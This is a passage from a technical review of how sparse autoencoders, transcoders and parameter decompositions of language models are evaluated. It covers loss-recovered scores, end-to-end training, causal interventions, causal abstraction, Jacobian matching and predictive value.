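Here L_SAE is the loss with reconstructions, and L_zero is the loss after replacing every activation at that layer with zeros. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and an SAE that always returns zeros scores 0%.

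Replacing the activations with zeros does so much damage that an SAE can recover most of the loss and still make the model much worse. Suppose that the original model has a loss of 3.0 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the SAE raises it to 3.4, and zeros raise it to 12. The SAE then recovers 1 − 0.4/9, or 95.6%, of the loss. But an increase of 0.4 nats means that the probability of the correct token falls by about a third on a typical token. The zero baseline is also worse than guessing at random, since giving each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens the same probability leads to a loss of only 10.8 nats.

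With a less extreme baseline, the same SAE gets a much lower score:

| Loss of the baseline | Loss with the SAE | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.4 | 95.6% |
| 7 | 3.4 | 90% |
| 4 | 3.4 | 60% |

Gao and colleagues propose to express the damage from an SAE as the amount of computation needed to train a weaker model with the same loss. Researchers can estimate this amount because, within a family of language models, loss falls fairly predictably as training computation increases. For example, if each tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss by 0.2 nats, an SAE that adds 0.4 nats raises the loss to that of a model trained with a hundredth of the computation.

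When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their 16-million-latent SAE, the loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation. By the usual formula, the same SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss. Both figures are correct, but only the first clearly shows that the SAE omits much of what GPT-4 gained from training.

The compute figure has its own drawbacks. It requires a reliable curve for the model's family, which outside researchers often lack. A smaller model with the same average loss may also make quite different mistakes from the large model with an SAE. And the 10% is for one SAE at one layer. Tracing a computation through the network usually requires SAEs at several layers, and their errors can add up.

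### Why equal errors can have unequal effects

The reconstruction error is e = x̂ − x. The model's last step turns each token's score, called a logit, into a probability. The error changes the logits by about Je, where J is the matrix of slopes that describes how the logits respond to small changes in the activation.

We can expand the KL divergence in powers of this change. *Resting Neurons, Active Insights* (2025), a paper on sparse activations in language models, derives the terms. The constant term is zero because the divergence between p and itself is zero. The linear term is zero too, because the divergence is at its minimum there. The first term that remains is quadratic:

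D_KL(p ‖ q) ≈ ½ eᵀGe, with G = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

The matrix in brackets is the Fisher information of the output, which measures how strongly the probabilities respond to the logits. The damage is half the variance of the changes in the logits, with each token weighted by its probability, so an error that raises every logit by the same amount does no damage. For simplicity, the formula covers only the prediction at the same token, though an error can also affect later predictions.

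Suppose that a model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 50% each. One unit along a first direction in activation space raises the logit for "yes" by 4, and one unit along a second direction raises it by 0.1. An error of length 0.1 has a squared size of 0.01 in either direction, but the divergence is about 0.02 nats along the first and 1,600 times smaller along the second. The divergence also depends on the context. If the model gave "yes" a probability of 99%, the same error along the first direction would produce a divergence of only about 0.0008 nats.

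*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) describes G as a way to measure distance by changes in the model's predictions. Moving in some directions adds no distance because it does not affect the output. The paper uses G as motivation but does not compute it in its experiments. G differs for every activation, so using it at scale would take a lot of compute.

Engineers who compress a model's weights face the same problem and often simplify it. *Optimal Formats for Weight Quantisation* (2025) starts from the same quadratic formula but ignores interactions between weights. It gives each weight matrix one average sensitivity, so rounding errors count for more in the more sensitive matrices. These averages vary considerably between matrices, so even this crude weighting differs from plain squared error.

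The formula holds only for small errors. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, moved activations increasingly far in a fixed direction and measured the KL divergence. It typically stayed low at first and then rose roughly linearly rather than quadratically. Researchers therefore need to run the substitution test itself for errors as large as those of real SAEs.

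Among similar SAEs, squared error can still be a good guide to how much the reconstruction damages the model's predictions. When Gao and colleagues fixed the number of active latents (L0) and changed only the width, KL divergence and the increase in loss both varied smoothly with squared error. The relationship could break down when they changed the number of active latents after training.

### Are SAE errors unusually harmful?

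If SAE errors pointed in random directions, they would on average change the model's output as much as random errors of the same size. Gurnee tested this on GPT-2 with 2 million tokens by replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, and then with random points at the same distance from the originals. The reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random points, depending on the layer. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention layers, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

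Several simple explanations for the gap failed. Correcting for shrinkage did not remove it, and a few extreme tokens did not cause it, because the whole distribution had shifted. Errors accumulating over a text did not fully explain it either. When Gurnee replaced the activation of a single token, the reconstruction still damaged the prediction at that token more than twice as much as a random error did.

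However, the damage varied a lot. For individual tokens, Gurnee compared the reconstruction with 500 random errors of the same size. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as the random errors, but many others did far more. A token's frequency did not predict the gap.

Gurnee concluded that SAEs make systematic errors and that reducing the squared error further might not make them more faithful. One commenter suggested an explanation more favorable to SAEs. Later layers may filter out a small random error as noise because it is nearly perpendicular to every direction they use. An SAE that has found the right directions but gets their strengths slightly wrong would instead make errors in directions the model is sensitive to. Gurnee replied that reconstructions should then almost always be worse than random errors, which did not fit the large variation. Others suspected that SAEs leave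 out some concepts, or that the comparison was unfair because activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

Lee and Heimersheim followed up the last suggestion. They drew pairs of artificial activations from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and used the difference between the two as the direction of a random error. These errors mostly lie in the directions in which real activations vary. On average, they did about as much damage as SAE errors of the same size. The damage was nearly equal in layer 6 but differed more in some other layers.

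So SAE errors no longer look strange, at least on average. But this correction changes only what they are compared with. The reconstructions still damage GPT-2's predictions as much as Gurnee measured, and their errors still do more harm than equally large squared errors spread evenly over all directions.

According to *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, a linear map from the activation can predict about half of an SAE's error vector. If an SAE left out concepts that have their own directions, much of its error would be predictable in this way. The rest may include other kinds of error, such as those the SAE itself introduces. Larger SAEs also mostly do poorly on the same texts as smaller ones.

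O'Neill and colleagues found support for the idea of missing concepts. They trained SAEs for two Gemma models on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. Compared with general-purpose SAEs, these explained about 15–20% more variance, recovered more of the loss, and left less error that a linear map could predict. One of their latents was for infectious mononucleosis, a concept rare in ordinary text.

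### Training an SAE on the model's output

If the output is what matters, one can train on it directly. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replaced the squared error in an SAE's loss with the KL divergence from the substitution test:

loss = KL divergence between the outputs + λ‖z‖₁

The language model's weights stay fixed, and only the SAE learns. Training takes longer because every step has to run the rest of the model. In the first large test of this approach, Braun and colleagues trained such end-to-end SAEs on GPT-2 and compared them with ordinary ones. They examined three SAEs from one layer in detail:

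| Training target | Active latents (L0) | Latents in use | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 69.4 | 26,000 | about 0.145 |
| KL divergence | 27.5 | 22,000 | about 0.145 |
| KL divergence and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | about 0.125 |

The end-to-end SAE needed only 40% as many active latents as the ordinary one for the same increase in loss. At an L0 of about 40, the ordinary SAE raised the loss by 0.228 nats and the end-to-end SAE by 0.099. Giving ordinary SAEs more latents or twice as much data did not noticeably help. In this layer, ordinary SAEs therefore used many of their active latents for details that had little effect on GPT-2's predictions.

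But GPT-2 was computing similar predictions in a partly different way. With the end-to-end SAE, the activations in every later layer were much further from the originals than with the ordinary SAE. End-to-end SAEs trained from different seeds also learned quite different latents, which suggests that many dictionaries can produce nearly the same output.

To repair this, Braun and colleagues added a third term, the squared error between the original activations and the new ones in each later layer, averaged over those layers. Suppose that the SAE replaces the activation at layer l of a network with L layers. If aₖ is the original activation at layer k and âₖ is the one that follows from the reconstruction, the term is

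β/(L − l) × Σ ‖âₖ − aₖ‖², summed over the layers after l and before the output

The number β sets the weight of this term. The SAE can still ignore details at its own layer if they don't affect later layers. With this term, the errors in later layers became almost the same as with an ordinary SAE, and separately trained SAEs learned similar latents again. The SAE used about nine more active latents than with KL divergence alone, but the loss was slightly lower.

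The extra term favors some directions over others. Braun and colleagues found a direction that the ordinary SAE represented well but the end-to-end SAE with this term did not. The direction had little effect on the output, so leaving it out improves the explanation of GPT-2's current predictions, but it also makes the SAE less useful to an auditor who needs that direction later.

Training on the output also does not ensure that each atom has a strong effect on it. Lee and Heimersheim took latents that were inactive on a text, added their atoms to the activation, and measured the change in output. At similar L0 values, atoms from SAEs trained only on KL divergence had the weakest effect of the three types of SAE tested. This may be because their directions are spread more evenly over activation space. The comparison may be unfair, since end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance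 at a given L0.

### A short fine-tune

End-to-end training took Braun and colleagues 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) tried a faster version, with ordinary training for 475 million tokens followed by 25 million tokens of training on squared error and KL divergence together. The method rescales the divergence to the size of the squared error before adding the two.

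This short final stage reduced the damage to the loss by 20–50%. On Gemma-2-2B, it matched or beat full end-to-end training with 40, 80 or 160 active latents, but did worse with 20. Rank-2 updates to the SAE's weight matrices captured more than half of the improvement, even though they can shift the atoms only along directions in one shared plane. The substitution score can therefore improve a lot without the set of concepts changing much.

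The fine-tune did not reliably improve scores for concepts either. In ReLU SAEs, it raised the scores for sparse probing and RAVEL but lowered the score for spurious correlation removal. In TopK SAEs, the changes were smaller and the RAVEL score fell. SAEs that Karvonen trained end to end from the start had about the same loss as the fine-tuned ones, but clearly worse scores on RAVEL and absorption.

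Karvonen offers two explanations. End-to-end training has to process whole texts in order, so each batch contains related activations, whereas ordinary training shuffles them. This may harm the dictionary, although larger batches made little difference to the fine-tune. Another possibility is that end-to-end latents are closer to what the model computes, and that the benchmarks favor concepts people easily recognize. The substitution test can't settle this, since both kinds of SAE pass it about equally well.

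### Can a certificate guarantee faithfulness?

Substitution tests use a sample of text, so the damage on new text could be larger. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's certification framework turns the measurements into a bound that holds with a chosen probability for new text from the same source:

original model's loss ≤ loss with reconstructions + average change in loss + allowance for latents not seen before + margin for sampling error

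The third term covers texts that activate latents outside a set collected in advance. A certificate counts as informative, or "non-vacuous", if the right-hand side is lower than the loss from giving every token the same probability. For Llama-3-8B, that uniform loss is 16.97 bits per token.

Bounding the left-hand side doesn't require an SAE, since researchers can measure the original model's loss directly and get a tighter bound, as Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge. They use the SAE to find out whether its reconstructions preserve enough of the model's behavior for the bound to remain informative.

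Their threshold is very lenient, however. In their setup, Llama's own loss is 5.29 bits. Ignoring the last two terms, an SAE could raise it to about 11.1 bits and still pass, because the loss with reconstructions and the increase would add up to 11.1 + 5.8 = 16.9 bits. The results for individual layers show what this permits:

| Layer with the SAE | KL divergence (bits) | Same most likely token | Loss (bits) | Can pass with enough data |
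|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.05 | 1% | 15.72 | No |
| 16 | 5.93 | 18% | 10.72 | No |
| 20 | 3.87 | 36% | 8.73 | Yes |
| 30 | 1.11 | 67% | 6.21 | Yes |

The SAE can be certified even though, at layer 20, its reconstructions change Llama's most likely next token almost two-thirds of the time. The uniform guess is too easy a baseline to beat, like the zeros in the loss-recovered formula. A more useful certificate would directly bound the KL divergence or how often the top token changes.

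The framework is more helpful for showing where the damage occurs. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal compared the two versions of Llama after each further block of layers. Errors introduced at layers 4 and 8 grew sharply within one or two blocks, while errors from layer 24 onwards started smaller and hardly grew. Layers differed much less in GPT-2, so this pattern is not general. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also kept only the strongest latents for each token, even when the SAE had not been trained that way, which may explain part of the very poor results in early layers.

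### Rare behavior and equivalent codes

The increase in loss, like other averages over ordinary text, can hide damage to rare behavior, and Gurnee's results suggest that the damage is uneven in practice. It would help to report the tokens with the largest increases as well as the average, and to run the test on texts that matter for a particular use, such as medical questions or requests for dangerous information.

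Even a perfect score on every possible text would not identify the concepts, because the later layers receive only the reconstruction, not the code. In the earlier example of absorption, the reconstruction of "short" is exact, so that SAE gets the same score on the substitution test as one whose latent fires on every word that starts with S.

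## Does a causal effect show that a concept is the right one?

Changing one latent at a time can reveal the difference between these two SAEs. If a researcher switches off "starts with S" while the model processes "short", the model should become worse at naming the word's first letter. In the SAE with absorption, this has no effect because the latent was already off.

### Changing one latent

To change a latent, the researcher runs the model up to the SAE's layer, encodes the activation x and picks a new strength z′ for one latent in place of its old strength z. The decoder is linear, so this changes the reconstruction by a multiple of the latent's atom d. The researcher can add the same multiple to the original activation, which keeps the SAE's reconstruction error out of the test:

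x′ = x + (z′ − z)d

The remaining layers then run on x′, and the researcher compares the output with the original one.

Researchers commonly choose one of three values for z′. Setting z′ to zero removes the latent. Setting it to a high value, which researchers call steering, makes the model behave as if the concept were strongly present. Setting it to the latent's strength on another text is a transplant, as in the RAVEL test with Paris and Tokyo.

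Before intervening on a latent, the researcher should write down what should change if its label is right and what should stay the same. For example, removing a "French text" latent should not change the topic. It also helps to compare the effect with that of pushing the activation equally far along the atoms of other latents, since almost any large enough push changes the output somehow.

A successful experiment can support three claims. The weakest is that the latent affects the output. A stronger claim is that it does so in the way its label suggests, so that the "French text" latent changes the language and little else. The strongest is that the unmodified model relies on the quantity this latent measures to determine the output language.

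### Steering

Steering experiments mostly test whether latents affect the output as labeled. *AxBench* (2025), a steering benchmark, found that even simple baselines did better than SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that this result underrated SAEs. When they selected and labeled latents with a supervised procedure, SAEs came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute and that the benchmark uses as a reference. So good latents for steering often exist, but finding them may take supervision, and SAEs were originally attractive because they didn't need any.

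If readable latents were also the best ones for steering, researchers could use auto-interpretability scores to choose an SAE. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 90 SAEs on three language models, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity. For 100 latents from each SAE, they added a multiple of the atom to the activation while the model answered ordinary instructions. A language model then rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria, which were expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a zero on any criterion makes the score 0.

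Kendall's rank correlation between interpretability and steering was 0.30. If there are no ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active latents and −0.22 among those with about 520, but each group had only 15 SAEs, so the negative correlation could easily be noise.

Wang and colleagues suspected that latents with hardly any effect on the output were obscuring a stronger correlation between interpretability and steering scores. They measured how much amplifying each latent changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens, and kept the latents with the largest changes. Selecting latents this way raised steering scores by 53% on average over the best earlier method, but the correlation with interpretability fell to about zero.

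The weak link fits the earlier experiment in which shuffling an SAE's atoms left its auto-interpretability score unchanged. Steering depends on those atoms.

### Activations the model never produces

Steering a variable can have exactly the labeled effect even if the unmodified model never uses that variable. Suppose that part of an activation consists of two numbers, (a, b). On real text, a is 1 for French and −1 for English, but no later layer reads it. Raising b to 1 would make later layers switch the output to French, but b is 0 on all real text, and something else determines the model's output language.

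The direction halfway between the two axes is (1, 1)/√2. The activation's component along it is 0.71 for French text and −0.71 for English text, so it detects French perfectly. Transplanting the French value into an English activation changes (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the model starts writing French. A latent with this direction would therefore pass both a detection test and an intervention test. But it detects French only through the first coordinate, which does not affect the model's output, and it changes the output only through the second, which never varies on real text.

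According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Makelov and colleagues showed that transplants of this kind can succeed through such a dormant pathway, but other researchers dispute how often this happens in practice.

The transplant in this example works only because it creates (0, 1), an activation that no text produces. Real interventions often have a similar problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) compared natural activations with those created by three popular methods, including SAEs. The created activations differed from natural ones more than two samples of natural activations differ from each other, even though the methods were good at producing the expected behavior.

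This problem is especially likely with steering, because researchers may raise a latent's activation well above its usual maximum. Removing a latent can also create an impossible combination of concepts, such as potatoes without food, that the later layers never received in training.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* distinguishes harmless unusual activations from those that change which mechanism produces the answer. It scores detection methods on constructed cases where the correct verdict is known. An earlier paper proposed a loss that makes interventions more natural overall, but this loss does not specifically target the harmful activations.

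### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction makes the strongest of the three claims precise. A researcher writes a simple algorithm with named variables and proposes which part of the network's activations corresponds to each variable. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable always has the same effect on the answer as changing the corresponding part of the activations.

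*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a task with four inputs, split into a left pair and a right pair. The answer is "yes" if the inputs match within both pairs or within neither. One possible algorithm computes whether the left pair matches (L) and whether the right pair matches (R), then compares L with R.

Suppose an input has an equal left pair and an unequal right pair, so the answer is "no". If we copy L from another input whose left pair is unequal, L and R are both false and the answer becomes "yes". The researcher then makes the same swap in the network. An invertible function φ rewrites the activation so that L has its own coordinates. The researcher copies those coordinates from the other input's activation, undoes φ and runs the remaining layers. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network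 gives the algorithm's answer.

Researchers train φ to maximize this accuracy. They usually allow only linear functions such as rotations, in keeping with the idea that concepts are directions, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter and colleagues proved that, without such a limit, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task, under fairly mild assumptions. The most important are that different inputs always lead to different activations, and that every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output. A flexible enough φ can then work as a lookup table, regardless of how the network normally solves the task. It identifies the inputs involved in a swap and returns an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm would give.

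The proof describes an extreme case of overfitting, but trained functions came close to it. Sutter and colleagues used a neural network as φ and reached over 80% accuracy on the task with two pairs, in a network with random weights. They also tested language models on sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. The accuracy reached 100% in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With linear functions, it came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

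Restricting the test to linear functions makes it informative, but also assumes that the model stores its variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions small recurrent networks with clearly non-linear representations, but reports no known pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable this way.

An SAE latent is fairly constrained by comparison, because its encoder has only one linear step and a threshold. But a researcher who searches 65,000 latents for one that passes a test regains some of the flexibility. Repeating the same search on a network with random weights would show how much of the success comes from searching.

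### The right output from the wrong mechanism

With an SAE, the original layers still do all the computing. A transcoder replaces a layer's computation with its own, which may work differently even if it gives the same outputs. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows how this can happen. It is an informal note from Anthropic that describes its results as very preliminary.

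The layer in the toy model returns the absolute value of each number in its input. Two neurons per number are enough:

|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

The training inputs contain zeros and random values between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on them with a sparsity penalty learned almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made 5% of the inputs identical. This repeated input, p, has a 1 in the first three places and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder now learned an extra latent, whose contribution to the output has the form

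p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

With λ = 1 and b = 2, for example, the latent has a strength of 3 − 2 = 1 on p and returns exactly p. The ordinary latents for the first three numbers had rotated so that they stayed off on p. The transcoder therefore needs one active latent for p instead of three, which lowers the average L0 by 0.1 if p makes up 5% of the data. Olah found that such latents depend on the product of how often the input repeats and how strong the sparsity penalty is.

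Experiments on the transcoder would not expose the problem. The extra latent fires almost only on p, so a researcher could label it "input p", and removing it would remove the output for p, as the researcher would expect. Yet the original layer has no mechanism specific to p and handles each number separately. The layer and the latent differ on inputs close to p. If the third number falls to 0.9, the layer returns 1, 1 and 0.9 in the first three places, while the latent in the example returns 0.9 in all three.

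Olah points out that a transcoder can't depart very far from the model, because it has to reproduce the output of a single layer in a single step. Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom, since each of their latents can write to many later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates such a departure in a toy model with a known mechanism. Where the model computes B from A and then C from B, the transcoder can learn to produce both B and C directly from A. The outputs are correct, but a researcher relying on the transcoder would wrongly conclude that blocking B leaves C unchanged. The paper also finds that common sparsity penalties can reward this shortcut.

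### Matching derivatives

Olah's suggested remedy is to match the layer's derivatives as well as its outputs. A layer's Jacobian is a table of slopes that shows how fast each output changes as each input changes. For the first three numbers of p, the original layer's Jacobian is

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Output 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Output 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

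because each output depends only on its own input. For the latent in the example, all nine entries are 1, because raising any of the three inputs raises all three outputs. The layer and the transcoder agree on the output at p but disagree on six of the nine slopes.

Jacobian matching adds the squared size of this disagreement to the training loss:

‖J_layer − J_transcoder‖²

Calculating both tables in full would take too much compute for a real model. But if v is a random vector whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of ‖(J_layer − J_transcoder)v‖² equals the sum of the squared differences between the tables' entries, and each sample takes little compute. In the toy model, penalizing this quantity removed the latent for p, though some of the ordinary latents remained slightly rotated.

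The penalty catches transcoders that are right on the training inputs but would respond wrongly to small changes in them. It also provides information about individual latents, which squared error does not. The Jacobian of a ReLU transcoder is a sum with one term for each active latent, its atom multiplied by its encoder row. When only one latent switches on, the Jacobian changes by that latent's term, which determines the directions of its atom and encoder row up to sign. If two latents always switch on together, the change reveals only the sum of their terms, so the latents can still mix two concepts.

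Training could also satisfy the penalty in an unintended way, through latents that have large weights but are barely active. Olah doubts that a perfect match is desirable if the model uses superposition. When a concept is spread over ten neurons, switching it on also opens nine weaker pathways that belong to other concepts, and a good transcoder should probably leave those out.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured how closely the Jacobians of real transcoders match those of the original layers. They treated each Jacobian as one long list of numbers and calculated the cosine similarity. In a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, the similarity was only about 0.3. Almost all of it came from latents that closely copy a single neuron of the original layer. Those latents alone also reached about 0.3, while all the others together reached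 about 0.05. In most of their retraining experiments, these copies also made up more than half of the latents that reappeared with a different seed.

This is awkward because researchers adopted transcoders as an alternative to neurons. In another test, Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced the layer's output with one built from its most active neurons and a trained linear correction. This replacement changed the model's predictions less than the transcoder's output did, although its reconstruction error was much higher. Some of what the transcoder reconstructs well therefore has little influence on the model's predictions.

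The other latents may still be readable. For 76% of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder latent fired on the phrase in the text that activated it most, compared with almost none for neurons. Such a latent could describe a real pattern in the text that the layer does not compute as a separate unit. But the Jacobian only covers small changes, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test whether these latents predict the effects of larger changes.

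### A language model with known mechanisms

Comparing latents with the true mechanisms requires a model whose mechanisms are known. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer language model on short children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at a time. Each MLP layer's output is then exactly the sum of eight known vectors, one per active neuron, each multiplied by that neuron's activation. The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret, scoring 0.87 on an auto-interpretability test where guessing gives 0.5. Neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss scored 0.61.

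The researchers trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer. The SAE had to rebuild the layer's output from that output, and the transcoder had to predict it from the layer's input. Both had 8,192 latents with 8 active, so the true vectors were a possible solution for both. For each true vector, the researchers found the most similar atom and averaged the similarities:

| | Normalized reconstruction error | Average cosine similarity with the true vectors |
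|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.038 | 0.465 |
| Transcoder | 0.010 | 0.709 |

The SAE had the right width and L0 and a reconstruction error below 4%, but its atoms were still about 62° from the true vectors on average. The closest of 8,192 random directions in this space would be about 76° away (a cosine similarity of about 0.24). Poor reconstruction can't explain this mismatch, although it might explain the one in the earlier experiments with artificial data.

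Korznikov and colleagues think the transcoder did better because predicting the layer's output from its input is harder than copying the output. Many sets of atoms can rebuild the outputs, but fewer also allow a simple rule for determining, from the layer's input alone, when each atom should be active.

The comparison favors transcoders because the layer has the same design as a TopK transcoder. Korznikov and colleagues therefore repeated it with other values of L0 and with the BatchTopK and Matryoshka designs, and the transcoder's similarity was at least 1.5 times as high every time. But all of these versions still pass the input through one linear map and add up vectors, as the layer does, so an ordinary layer with many active neurons might give a different result. A similarity of 0.709 also still means an average angle of about 45°, even though a perfect solution was available.

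### Decomposing weights by switching parts off

The experiments described so far test a decomposition after training. Some weight decompositions instead include the causal test in the training objective. This test is necessary because many different sets of parts can sum exactly to the original weights.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) calls a part causally important for an input to the extent that nobody can reduce it without changing the model's output. The method before it, attribution-based parameter decomposition, estimated from gradients which parts mattered and kept only those. The stochastic method instead trains a small network to predict an importance g between 0 and 1 for each part on each input. It then rebuilds each weight matrix with every part multiplied by a random number m:

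W′ = Σ m_c P_c, with m_c between g_c and 1

Here P_c is the c-th part, a rank-one matrix. A part with importance 1 stays fully on, while a part with importance 0 can have any strength from zero to full. One term of the loss penalizes changes in the model's output, and another penalizes the total importance.

Varying the unneeded parts separately matters because parts can cancel each other out. Suppose that one part adds 5 to a token's logit and another subtracts 5. Switching both off has no effect, but switching off either one alone changes the output, so both count as important. Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which every training input has its own part that reproduces the model's output on that input. With all the other parts off, this lookup table matches the model on every training input, although anyone could build it without looking inside the model. It fails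 when training switches some of the other parts back on, because they interfere. A transcoder lacks this protection against a latent for one repeated input.

Such methods have recovered known mechanisms in small networks, including some in superposition. In text, the predicted importance of a part has to depend on context as well as on the word. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) illustrates this with a phrase containing both "river bank" and "bank manager", where the second "bank" probably matters more for what follows "manager". According to the paper, switching parts off is also an imperfect measure of causes, because parts interact.

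Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition of a 67-million-parameter language model uses about 10,000 parts, and an average token needs 205 of them. Splitting seems much less of a problem than in transcoders. When the researchers made eight times as many parts available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders used nearly all their latents.

The decomposed model's predictions depend on what happens to the unneeded parts. The last column converts each loss into a share of the original model's training, much like the 10% figure for GPT-4:

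| Version of the model | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts on | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded parts at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Unneeded parts off | 2.94 | 12% |

The model does worse with the unneeded parts off, so they contribute something. When a search picks the most harmful combination of these parts, the damage is far greater. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. The decomposition is therefore far from the ideal in which every combination of unneeded parts is harmless. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that this ideal may be too strict, because a search can add up faint noise from many inactive parts, but they do not know how much robustness is enough.

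One of their examples shows why the harder test is useful. After "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. With everything else switched off, 14 parts are enough to predict the bracket. That set fails completely once a search can switch the other parts back on, and a set chosen to withstand such a search has 158 parts. With the unneeded parts off, removing the layer 1 attention outputs from the larger set left the bracket's probability at almost 1. Removing the same outputs from the actual model lowered it to 0.015. A researcher who had experimented only on the simplified version would have concluded that those outputs were irrelevant.

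Bushnaq and colleagues also used the decomposition to edit the model by hand. One part is active on the first character of emoticons, such as a colon. They changed the direction this part writes to so that it would promote the letter "o", and the model then predicted surprised faces (":o"). LoRA fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same with fewer side effects. With only 10 examples, fine-tuning caused fewer side effects than the manual edit near the emoticons but more in other text. The researchers call the example cherry-picked because they chose emoticons after noticing that a few parts seemed to deal with nothing else.

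## Does the decomposition help people predict what the model will do?

Bushnaq and colleagues knew which output they wanted to change before they edited the emoticon part. An auditor usually doesn't know where the problem is, and has to predict what the model will do with inputs nobody has tried.

### Predictive value in bits

Take a new input, the model's behavior on it (such as answering or refusing), and a record of past inputs and outputs. A predictor, who may be a person or another AI model, gives each possible behavior a probability. The log loss is the average of −log₂ q, where q is the probability the predictor gave to what the model then did. The predictive value of an explanation is the amount by which it lowers this loss:

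value = (log loss given input and record) − (log loss given input, record and explanation)

For an ideal predictor, this equals the conditional mutual information between the behavior and the explanation, which is never negative. Because the predictor has the input in both cases, an explanation gets no credit for repeating what is already in the input.

Suppose that a model refuses half of a set of borderline medical questions. A predictor who sees no pattern in its past answers gives each outcome 50% and loses 1 bit per question. A decomposition then suggests that the model refuses questions about drug doses, and this rule turns out to be right for 90% of new questions. A predictor who trusts the rule at 90% now loses −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or 0.47 bits, so the explanation is worth 0.53 bits per question. Other predictors would get a different value from the same explanation:

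| Predictor | Loss without explanation | Loss with explanation | Value in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees no pattern, trusts the rule at 90% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Already has a rule of thumb that is right 80% of the time | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Sees no pattern, trusts the rule at 99% | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Sees no pattern, trusts the rule at 99.99% | 1.00 | 1.33 | −0.33 |

The second row assumes that the old rule of thumb adds nothing to the new one. All four predictors are right 90% of the time once they follow the explanation. Barez and colleagues' measure, which counts correct predictions, would therefore give the last row the same 40-point gain as the first. Log loss also penalizes misplaced confidence.

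An auto-interpretability score measures how well a label predicts when a latent fires, not what the model does. The label "French text" may predict a latent's firing perfectly and still have a predictive value of zero, since the predictor can already see that the prompt is in French. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, call such scoring "entirely correlational". They also tested how well they themselves could recognize latents without any description. Shown five texts, they identified the one that did not activate a given latent 65% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. This is good evidence that many latents respond to something a person can recognize, but it is not evidence about the model's output.

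A stricter test would connect the two by having a language model predict the strengths of all the latents from their descriptions, then running the rest of the original network on the predicted strengths instead of the real ones. If the descriptions captured everything that matters, the output would hardly change. Paulo and Belrose tried this in earlier work and got mostly negative results.

### Latents against ordinary classifiers

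Researchers rarely measure directly whether a decomposition helps people predict what a model will do. The largest comparisons between SAEs and simpler tools test a related task, detecting a property of the input from the model's activations. An SAE's latents can't contain more information than the activation, so a good classifier with unlimited data would never need the SAE. With little or poor data, an SAE might help by letting the classifier choose among a few meaningful latents instead of thousands of raw numbers.

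In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They used activations from Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on them. They compared it with five standard methods trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

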